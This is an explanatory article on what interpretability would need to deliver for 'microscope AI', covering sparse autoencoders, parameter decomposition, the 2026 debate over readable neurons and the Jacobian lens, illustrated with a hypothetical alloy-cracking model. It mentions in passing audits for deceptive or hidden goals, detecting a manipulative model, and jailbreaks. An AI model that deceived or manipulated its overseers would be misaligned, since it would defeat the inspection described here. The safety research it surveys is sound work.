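# Interpretability capabilities that microscope AI would require

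## What microscope AI asks of interpretability

Microscope AI is a proposal for learning from powerful artificial intelligence without deploying it or acting on its outputs. Researchers would train a model on data about some subject, inspect its internals to work out what it has learned, and use that knowledge to make their own decisions. The idea comes from Chris Olah, who studies the insides of neural networks, and Hubinger (2019) set it out in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* after long exchanges with him. Olah usually illustrates the idea with Google Translate. People use the program to translate sentences, but a microscope version would let a linguist study all the linguistic knowledge it acquired in training without asking for a translation.

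The motive for microscope AI was safety. Olah thought his field had accepted too easily that it must build agents, systems that act in the world themselves. He also doubted that microscopes could keep up with agents commercially. In a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he described microscope AI as harder to achieve than agents or "oracles" that give advice, and "probably less competitive in some sense". Some versions of the proposal add a safety audit during training to look for dangerous goals, deception or hidden behaviour.

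Microscope AI is sometimes confused with two tools that have similar names. OpenAI Microscope is a collection of pictures of the layers and neurons in eight vision models. The "AI microscope" in the title of Waters (2025), *Anthropic Develops AI 'Microscope' to Reveal the Hidden Mechanics of LLM Thought*, is a way to look inside Anthropic's language models. Both are tools for studying models, whereas microscope AI uses a model to study whatever its training data describe. An explanation of the model therefore has to teach people something about the world as well.

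### Inside a transformer

In a hypothetical example, a materials laboratory trains a network on several million records of cast alloys, each giving the composition, the cooling conditions and whether the piece cracked as it solidified. For alloys that were not in the training data, the network predicts cracking more accurately than any existing theory.

Hot cracking happens when a casting shrinks and strains as it freezes, mostly late in freezing, when too little liquid remains to fill the cracks that open. *High-throughput Alloy and Process Design for Metal Additive Manufacturing* (2023) lists several ways to predict it. The simplest predicts a greater tendency to crack when there is a wider gap between the temperatures at which an alloy starts and finishes freezing. A criterion from Clyne and Davies divides the time during which the casting is vulnerable to cracking by the time during which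 it can relieve its stresses. The hypothetical network predicts cracking better than both, but nobody can tell why from its predictions alone.

Suppose that the network is a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. It cuts its input into small pieces, or tokens, and turns each one into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so that the numbers standing for "cooling rate" can take in something from the numbers standing for "nickel". The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position by itself. Both parts read from a running list and add their results to it. This running list, which every layer reads from and adds to, is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step at layer ℓ as

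$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after that layer. After the last layer the network converts the stream into its output, here the probability that the alloy cracks. It follows from the equation that the stream at any depth equals the starting list plus everything that the earlier parts have added, so researchers can split the final state into separate contributions. Unfortunately the contributions come sorted by component and not by meaning. One MLP may add information about sulphur, grain size and the date of the test, all in the same numbers.

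An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input position. A neuron is one hidden unit of a layer and outputs a single number. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them inconvenient units to read. A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping them. Researchers therefore look for features, which are components of an activation, usually directions, that each stand for one concept. If φ is the direction for "wide freezing range", φ·h measures how strongly the activation h expresses it. Barez and colleagues require that a feature predict the presence of its concept and that changing the feature change the behaviour that goes with the concept, which is a stricter test than correlation. One common way to find candidate features is with a sparse autoencoder,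 a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features.

Two kinds of test help sort good candidates from bad. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen property from activations. If a probe can read grain size off the alloy network's activations, the information is present, but the network may not use it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that language models encode grammatical properties their tasks do not need. An intervention changes or deletes an internal component to see the effect. If erasing the grain-size direction leaves every prediction unchanged, the network is probably ignoring grain size, although later parts of a network can compensate for a deletion. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers removed attention heads,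 the parallel units of an attention layer, and the rest of the network partly compensated.

### Five demands

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that tries to explain how a network computes its outputs. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes its core belief as the view that neural networks have a mechanistic description people can understand. Microscope AI needs this belief to be true, and it needs methods that produce the description. This requirement consists of five demands, which researchers can test separately because a method can meet one and fail another.

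1. Find the concepts that the network uses, including new ones.
2. Recover how the network connects them in its reasoning.
3. Cover enough of the computation that nothing decisive is missing.
4. Show that the findings are true of the world.
5. Do this on the largest models at a bearable cost.

Anyone who inspected the alloy network would soon find a direction whose activation rises with the freezing range. Metallurgists would recognise it at once, which would be reassuring but teach them nothing. The useful knowledge is whatever lets the network outperform the theories, perhaps a quantity that combines trace elements with cooling history and sorts alloys in a way no textbook does. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct unit of information that recurs across contexts, and they stress that it need not match anything people can name. They add that most interpretability research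 has kept to concepts that people grasp readily. The most likely failure is that people find only what is already in textbooks. Mislabelling a new direction would be worse. If the alloys that most strongly activate it happen to be rich in sulphur, someone will call it "sulphur" and mistake the discovery for a known effect.

Even a perfect list of concepts leaves out how they work together. Suppose the inspectors find features for boron content and cooling speed, and interventions show that both matter. The network predicts that boron lowers the risk of cracking in slow-cooled castings and raises it in fast-cooled ones. If the inspectors miss this interaction and report that boron helps, a foundry may add it to a fast-cooled part, which may then crack even though every concept in the report was real. To avoid this, the inspectors have to recover a circuit, a set of units and the connections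 between them that together carry out one computation.

*Opening the Black Box* (2025) gives an example of a readable result about cracking, an explicit equation for the probability that a weld in the alloy K439B cracks. The equation couples heat input with heat accumulation, geometric constraint with wire diameter, and thermal stress with cooling rate, and it reaches 88% accuracy. An engineer can enter planned settings to get a risk, or search for settings that keep the risk below 10%. A list of the six factors alone would not allow either. The alloy network is also an easy case because it produces only one number. According to Barez and colleagues, most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produced a single token, and computations that span many tokens remain hard to identify and summarise.

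Coverage is hard to judge. Suppose the recovered circuits reproduce 95% of the network's predictions. That percentage measures the size of the unexplained remainder, the part of a network's activations or computation that a decomposition fails to reproduce, but not its importance. For example, the circuits might miss an interaction with traces of bismuth that matters for only one alloy in a thousand. If that alloy went into a turbine blade, the blade could crack even though the explanation was correct as far as it went. Such gaps are difficult to notice during the analysis. Barez and colleagues observe that when an analysis finds one real causal pathway, researchers struggle to tell whether it is sufficient or whether several others also contribute.

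Olah hoped for a nearly complete account of the network. According to Hubinger, Olah compares interpretability to reverse compilation, which would turn a network into code that people can read. The code would be faithful to the model, but it might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. That length is a problem because any summary of the code would also be incomplete.

An accurate description of what the network learned can still be wrong about metal. In the invented data, one supplier tested only castings that customers had returned as suspect, and happened to record temperatures to a tenth of a degree. The network could learn to associate decimals with cracks. Inspectors who discovered this would have read the network correctly, but they would have learned about the supplier's records, not about metal. Their rule about alloys would be an artefact, an apparent finding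 that comes from the method, the training data or chance rather than from a fact about the world.

Something similar has happened with real models. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, describe work by Vafa and colleagues, who trained models on planetary orbits. The models predicted the planets' paths accurately, but probing showed they had not internalised Newtonian mechanics, so no inspection could have extracted the law of gravity from them. Posner and colleagues conclude that interpretability explains "the *model*, not the *world*", and that models have to be pushed towards real mechanisms during training. The evidence in their survey is more mixed than this conclusion, because researchers have recovered real binding sites and structural motifs from models of proteins. Hu and colleagues' milder view fits this evidence better. They treat a mechanism inside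 a model as a source of hypotheses about the model's subject, precise enough to test by other means. For alloys, the laboratory would cast those for which the extracted rule and the Clyne-Davies ratio give different predictions, and count the cracks. Interventions on the network cannot replace this step, because they show only what the network does.

Finally, all of this might work on a small network but be infeasible on the model whose knowledge people want. In the 2021 interview, Olah said the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The largest language models then had hundreds of billions, several million times as many. A method can also fail simply because it is too expensive. If extracting the alloy rule costs more than casting ten thousand trial pieces, the foundry will cast the pieces. A method that works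 only on a shrunken copy of the network also fails if the copy no longer beats the theories, because the copy has lost the extra knowledge.

### The modest and the strong version

The alloy laboratory is pursuing a modest version of microscope AI, with a narrow scientific model and one finding that people can take away and test. The interpretability company Goodfire described a real project of this kind in January 2026. It had studied Pleiades, a model of chemical marks on DNA, to learn how the model detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in blood. The researchers traced the signal to properties of the fragments themselves and built a simple classifier based on that finding. The classifier generalised better to an independent group of patients than the classes of biomarker in the earlier literature.

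*Glyph* (2026), a system for reading models of clinical data, offers a broader check. Its automated procedure produced usable descriptions for 88.6% of the radiology-report concepts linked to future disease. At two outside sites, 76.6% and 86.7% of the descriptions still held. Its developers had expected high figures because the concepts came from text that already names clinical findings. People labelling concepts from a model of raw measurements would have much less help.

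The strong version of microscope AI proposes that people study the internals of a general model that surpasses them in most fields, instead of using the model. Olah placed this at the top of a ladder, where people understand a powerful system so completely that they become smarter themselves. Lower down, they understand one part of it, such as whether it is being manipulative at a given moment. Lower still, they catch some problems with some probability. Safety work is useful at every level, but the strong version of microscope AI requires the highest, where all five demands are much harder to meet.

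| Demand | Modest version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Find the concepts | One new concept is enough, and specialists have nearby vocabulary | Many valuable concepts may be new, in every field at once |
| Recover the connections | One relation, often behind a single prediction | Long chains of reasoning over many steps |
| Cover the computation | A gap mostly means a missed discovery, if trials check the finding | A gap may hide the consideration that would reverse a decision |
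| Show that findings are true | An experiment can usually settle it | Many conclusions, such as long-range forecasts, allow no quick experiment |
| Bearable cost | One team and a fairly small model | The largest models, in competition with simply asking them |

Olah's expectations matter most for the search for concepts. According to Hubinger, Olah had found that stronger models tend to have crisper and more readable concepts. For example, the image classifier InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. Olah guessed that this trend would continue up to roughly human level, after which concepts would stay crisp but become "quite alien". Microscope AI would be most useful past that point, when a model has learned things that people have not. Hubinger suspected that the expected drop in interpretability came from assuming that people work unaided, and that a person with AI assistance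 might keep up.

The comparison between microscope AI and simply asking a model for answers has become more pressing. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made its first discovery in molecular biology, and MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) describes AI companies presenting their systems as discoverers rather than as tools like microscopes. A laboratory that can ask a model for an answer needs a reason to spend months extracting it from the model's internals. One reason is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is getting a model to report what it knows rather than what a person would believe. Someone who doubts a model's answers may prefer knowledge that people have extracted and checked. Such knowledge suits a small number of important decisions that people make themselves, but it cannot be used to control a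 robot's hand or make thousands of small choices an hour.

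## Dividing a network into readable units

To extract the alloy network's rule, the inspectors must first decide which parts of the network to study. Suppose it describes each casting with 4,000 numbers at every layer. Even if each number could only be high or low, there would be $2^{4000}$ patterns, too many for anyone to learn what the network does by trying each one. The inspectors need units, which are parts that mean the same thing from one casting to the next and combine in a simple way. They could then identify the unit for "wide freezing range" once and recognise it in every later casting.

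Neurons are the obvious candidates because the network is already divided into them. But many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Findings like this led much of the field to look for other kinds of units.

### Overlapping concepts

Superposition became the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but if directions may overlap slightly, the number that fit grows exponentially with n. A network with more concepts than neurons could therefore give each concept its own direction, and the interference would stay small enough for the network to work as long as few concepts occur together.

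If this is right, neurons are the wrong units. Some neurons would have to represent several concepts, and those concepts might be otherwise unrelated, because a network could overlap its concepts in many almost equally good ways. The inspectors would have to separate the concepts before they could read any of them.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, however. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways in which they can arise. In the simplest, with two concepts and two neurons, concept A raises both neurons equally, while concept B raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. Each neuron responds to both concepts, but the two directions are at right angles, so they do not interfere. A neuron can also appear polysemantic because the network represents a concept non-linearly, or because it composes its representations without having separate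 features.

### Sparse autoencoders

The usual way to untangle concepts is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, which describes activations, in the words of Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, as "linear combinations of sparsely occurring directions". An encoder turns the activation h into a list of strengths f, one for each dictionary entry, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

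$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary's directions, each of length one, and b and c are offsets. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

$$L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The sum is the sparsity term, which penalises the total strength of the entries in use, and λ sets its weight. The simplest variant, TopK, keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, so it doesn't need the penalty.

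A small example shows what the sparsity term does. Suppose that the alloy network stores three concepts, sulphur, boron and slow cooling, in only two dimensions, 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

A casting with sulphur at strength 2, boron at 1 and slow cooling at 0 produces the activation $2d_1 + d_2 = (1.5, 0.87)$. A casting with strengths (3, 2, 1) produces $3d_1 + 2d_2 + d_3$, which is also (1.5, 0.87). The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to every strength leaves the activation unchanged, and (2 + t, 1 + t, t) fits it for any t from zero upwards. These strengths add up to 3 + 3t, which is smallest at t = 0, so the sparsity term favours (2, 1, 0). TopK with k = 2 gives the same answer, because every other option has three nonzero strengths.

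The activation gives no reason to choose (2, 1, 0). Later layers receive the same two numbers from both castings and respond identically. The choice depends on the assumption that few concepts occur together. If sulphur-rich castings in this foundry usually contained boron and cooled slowly, the SAE would produce the wrong strengths while reconstructing every activation perfectly.

A larger dictionary causes a different problem. It could include a fourth entry that points along (1.5, 0.87) and rebuilds the activation by itself, at a strength of 1.73. That is less than the 3 needed for separate sulphur and boron entries, so if the two elements often occur together, training will tend to produce one "sulphur with boron" entry even though the network stores them separately. The units therefore depend partly on the method, including the size of the dictionary, the sparsity setting and the data.

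### Whether dictionaries find the model's own units

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on real models show feature splitting, in which one entry in a small dictionary splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. "Boron" might become "boron in nickel alloys" and "boron in steels", and then split again. No dictionary size is obviously the right one, so an SAE cannot be used to determine how many concepts a model has.

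The features an SAE learns also depend on the random numbers its training starts from. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared dictionaries that differed only in those numbers. For one part of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, dictionaries with about 131,000 entries shared only 30% of their features. TopK dictionaries varied more than those trained with a sparsity penalty. A feature that appears in one dictionary but not in another may still describe the activations well, but it is weak evidence that the model itself uses that concept. Researchers who find a promising new concept in an SAE should at least check that it reappears when they retrain from a different random start.

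The choice of activations also affects which features an SAE finds. The June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an experiment with two SAEs on the same middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba. One SAE processed the activations for each token separately, and the other processed their average over a whole turn of conversation. When the model wrongly answered 95 to a puzzle asking for the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, the most active per-token features concerned arithmetic and digits, while the turn-averaged SAE found features for incorrect answers in number puzzles. A judge model that had to pick out a turn from ten using its features chose correctly 95% of the time with per-token features and 74% with turn-averaged features. But the judge preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description 77% of the time.

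Two features can also look alike and do different things. In the May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that both responded to the word "green" and promoted green-related words. Suppressing the first changed the answer from green to red, but suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature fed into later features about the numerical codes that web pages use for colours. When the researchers asked for green's code, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue. A unit's meaning therefore depends on both what activates it and which later parts of the network use it.

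A deeper difficulty is that some concepts are not directions at all. Temperature, for instance, can run along a curve inside a network, with cold at one end and heat at the other. Researchers call such a curve or surface a manifold. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied what SAEs do with these shapes, and Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, published in May 2026, summarises the work. The researchers trained SAEs on artificial data that contained doughnuts, spheres, Möbius strips and other shapes. Depending on how many entries the SAE could use at a time, it handled a shape in one of three ways:

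- Shattering gives every point on the shape its own entry.
- Compact capture describes all the points with a few shared entries, which act like coordinates.
- Dilution uses a moderate number of entries, each covering a region that partly overlaps its neighbours.

SAEs trained on real networks showed dilution. One feature responded to cold weather and another to extreme heat, and neither showed that the network represented temperature on a single scale. In the alloy network, dilution could hide the finding. If the relationship between cooling rate and cracking risk is a curve with a turning point, an inspector who reads the entries one by one will see "slow", "moderate" and "fast" and could miss the curve.

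A partial remedy is to group SAE features by how their activity depends on one another, then look at the shape that each group covers. Goodfire researchers did this and recovered several manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B without specifying them in advance. They do not think that processing SAE directions afterwards is the most efficient approach, and are designing methods to find manifolds directly. Even a large dictionary also has a limited number of entries, so if many of them cover one common curve, rarer concepts may get none. Those could include the concepts that people would use microscope AI to find.

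### Splitting the weights

SAEs divide up the activations a network computes for a given input, whereas parameter decomposition divides up the network's weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) presents the method as a possible solution to feature splitting and to the difficulty of defining a feature. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) was the first paper to apply it to every layer of a language model.

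Their method writes each matrix of weights W as a sum of simple pieces plus a small correction:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

A piece $u_c v_c^{\top}$ measures how far the incoming activation points along $v_c$ and adds a matching amount of $u_c$ to the output. Training pushes the pieces to add up to the original weights, each piece to be simple, and as few pieces as possible to be necessary for any given input. The most demanding requirement is that deleting any combination of the unnecessary pieces, wholly or in part, should leave the output almost unchanged.

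That requirement matters because two pieces can cancel each other out. If one raises the predicted risk of cracking by 10 points and another lowers it by 10, deleting both has no effect, so a test that deletes all the supposedly unnecessary pieces at once would miss their effects. Deleting either one alone shifts the prediction, which shows that both affect it. The requirement should also prevent feature splitting. If two pieces each produced the full response to boron, leaving the unneeded one in place would double the response.

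Nobody can test every combination, so the researchers sampled some at random and searched for others that did the most damage. They decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 pieces available, about 10,000 were used, and on average 205 of these were necessary at each position in a text. Many of the pieces had recognisable functions, and the researchers used their understanding of them to rewrite how the model predicts emoticons. They also described computations that several attention heads share, which has been difficult with SAEs and related methods.

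The result is closer to the network's own machinery than an SAE's dictionary is, because the pieces add up to the real weights. But the researchers still had to define "simple". Some decompositions contained pieces that did two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the incoming signal was positive or negative. To discourage this, the researchers added a penalty for pieces that are used too often, though they are not confident that it is the best choice. The pieces that count as necessary reproduce the model only roughly, and the model is tiny by current standards.

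### The dispute over neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, Goodfire, October 2026) argues that the field gave up on neurons too soon. Cammarata helped create the view he now rejects. In 2019, he and Olah found a circuit in an image model that seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons, and it became the original illustration of superposition. They assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from this combination. Cammarata now reports that none do, and he knows of no other published example of such a circuit.

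He also retrained InceptionV1, the image classifier in which early researchers had found almost no readable neurons in the last layer. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, but the same size and data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than the unrelated concepts that superposition predicts.

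Cammarata's main evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can have positive or negative outputs, and the two signs push the residual stream in opposite directions, so he counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Earlier studies rated neurons as much less interpretable. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI judged about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, and in an Anthropic study the median neuron in a small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

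Cammarata attributes most of the remaining muddle to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new meanings from old ones during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its meanings were unrelated.

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. Including weak activations brings in more loosely related topics. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He treats the figure as a rough guide, and for strong activations in small samples he puts the share of neurons with non-arbitrary meanings nearer 97%. The few per cent that nobody understands may be the most interesting for microscope AI, because a concept for which people have no word could easily end up there. In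 a model with a million neurons, each with two poles, 2 to 4% is 40,000 to 80,000 poles.

The essay drew both enthusiasm and criticism. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, gives the views of several researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), Nanda objected that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. Cammarata himself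 said some people had taken his claims too far, and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Cammarata's and Hilton's figures could both be right, because they measure different things. Cammarata estimates how many neurons have a function that someone can name, and Hilton estimates how much of a model's working anyone can explain. Someone could name the function of nearly every neuron and still be unable to explain how the neurons together produce the model's behavior.

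Earlier evidence on neurons was mixed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that MLP neurons were as sparse a set of units as SAE features. However, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons were a worse choice than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. That study used AlexNet, an old image classifier, so if Cammarata is right about architecture, its result may not carry over to newer models. *NeuronScope* (2026) treated many neurons in three open language models as polysemantic but separated their meanings automatically.

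#### Goodfire's tests

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed in November with more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router sends each token to a few experts.

The researchers first deleted the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on every token, and the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier parts drive each neuron and which later parts use its output, and sorted its activity into "modes" with different functions. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. Finally, they had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

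- For detection, a judge model used the description to decide whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- For simulation, a model predicted the neuron's strong activity token by token from the description. Putting the predicted values in place of the deleted neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- For input synthesis, a model wrote new text to activate the neuron, and this text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

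The simulation test provides the strongest evidence, because the predicted values have to replace the neuron's real activations inside the model. Detection against random text is much easier, since a description as loose as "American places" could separate a neuron for Colorado from random passages without showing what the neuron distinguishes. Tigges and colleagues also make a more cautious claim than the title of Cammarata's essay does. They found some genuinely polysemantic neurons, and their claims are mainly about strong activations, where descriptions work best and neurons have most of their effect.

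testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked which texts Goodfire had used. An explanation is worth more if it predicts behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and the post proposes trying the method on gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and puzzles whose rules the model must learn from the prompt. It also suggests a simple standard, which is whether the explanation is more informative than just reading the prompt. The alloy laboratory would have a similar concern, because descriptions that hold for common alloys may fail for the rare ones where the network beats the theories.

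inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether the sparsity holds in other models. The study covered 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each must keep on every token for its loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew much faster, so the number needed for each token rose in all four families of ordinary, or dense, models.

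| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The reply also questions the 92.2% figure. Goodfire's model has a shared expert that handles every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. When it is counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%, although ranking all the neurons together would require keeping only 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorts the tokens before they reach the neurons. The study did not check this in Goodfire's model. These results do not change the 90% estimate,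 because a network can need many neurons at once even if each has a clear function.

#### What a neuron writes

Much of the dispute is about whether to judge a neuron by what activates it or by what it does. A neuron with activation a adds a·w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed list of numbers. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, therefore looked at what neurons contribute to the output, using the J-lens, a technique for translating internal vectors into words. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the name "John" both when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns the writer of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases. An automated description of when it fires did not mention "John".

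Shone and Dunlap used this approach to test three common objections to neurons. The first is that neurons mix unrelated concepts, but they found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The second is that representations change between layers, which would make neurons hard to compare. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. The third is that facts are spread over many neurons. They confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

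*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as with trained methods.

Even if neurons are readable, superposition could exist elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, which needs compression much more, but not in MLP neurons, where it would create too much interference. Linsefors, who also worked on the parameter decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model, points out that the model's MLP layers contained fewer pieces in use than neurons. If the neurons were handling many more separate computations than there are neurons, the method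 should have found more pieces than neurons. This evidence comes from one small model, and the method might have merged some computations. If Linsefors is right, inspectors could read the steps of a computation from neurons but would still need SAEs or something similar to read the state that those steps work on.

### From readable units to a readable argument

If the case for neurons holds up, microscope AI would have a fixed set of units to study. Two laboratories that trained separate SAEs on the alloy network could end up with different lists of concepts and be unable to tell which was the network's own. If they studied neurons instead, they would be looking at the same units and would avoid the extra computation and distortion of a second network. They would still have to make choices, such as how weak an activation to count and whether to label a neuron by its inputs or its output,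 but they could compare these choices on the same neurons.

Readable neurons would not be enough to learn the alloy rule. For the largest Gemma 3 model, a list of the neurons needed for one token has about 286,000 entries, and reading one label a second would take more than three days. A short list would not be enough either. Accurate descriptions of the neurons for boron and cooling speed would not reveal that the effect of one depends on the other. A reader would also need to know how the neurons act on one another, including the signs and strengths of their connections and the conditions under which one cancels another.

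## Translating internal states into words

Some methods turn a whole activation directly into text, so researchers don't have to search for units or label neurons one by one. The text may be a ranked list of words, a few paragraphs of description or an answer to a question. However, each method's output is limited by the words and examples available to it.

The alloy network outputs only the probability of a crack, so it cannot produce words. Suppose the laboratory instead fine-tunes a general language model on the casting records, so that it predicts cracking as well as the alloy network and can also write sentences.

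### The Jacobian lens

Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens (J-lens) to read what neurons contribute. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

A language model chooses its next token by multiplying the final residual stream by a fixed matrix, $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. An older method, the logit lens, applies $W_U$ to earlier layers. Its output is often nonsense because a network can represent the same concept differently in early and final layers. The J-lens converts the activation into the final layer's format before applying $W_U$.

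To find the conversion, the researchers calculate how a tiny change to the activation at layer ℓ and position t alters the final residual stream, both at that position and at every later position t′. The result is a Jacobian, a square table in which row i, column j gives the change in the i-th number of the final stream per unit of change in the j-th number of the activation. They average these tables over positions and over 1,000 passages of text:

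$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To read an activation, they multiply it by this average table, rescale the result, multiply by $W_U$ to get a score for each token, and convert the scores into probabilities:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The tokens at the top of the list are the words that this activation, on average, makes the model more likely to produce now or later. Averaging over many unrelated passages separates this general tendency from effects specific to one passage, which mostly cancel out. For example, in a sentence listing alloying elements, almost any change might make "nickel" more likely.

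The J-lens predicts the next token poorly, but it is useful for showing the intermediate steps in a model's computation. The tuned lens, which researchers train to match the model's final output, predicts much better but tends to skip those steps. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successive depths.

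#### Swapping concepts

To test whether the model uses these words, the researchers swapped them. Each token has a J-lens vector, the direction that promotes it. Put the vectors for "spider" and "ant" side by side as the columns of a matrix V. The activation's coordinates along them are $c = V^{\dagger}h$, where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of V, and the intervention is

$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

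where σ exchanges the two coordinates. If the activation had 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", it now has 0.5 and 3, and everything else stays the same. Sonnet 4.5 then answered 6. In 50 two-step questions of this kind, swaps produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept also took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, so the "spider" vector was not just carrying a hidden "8".

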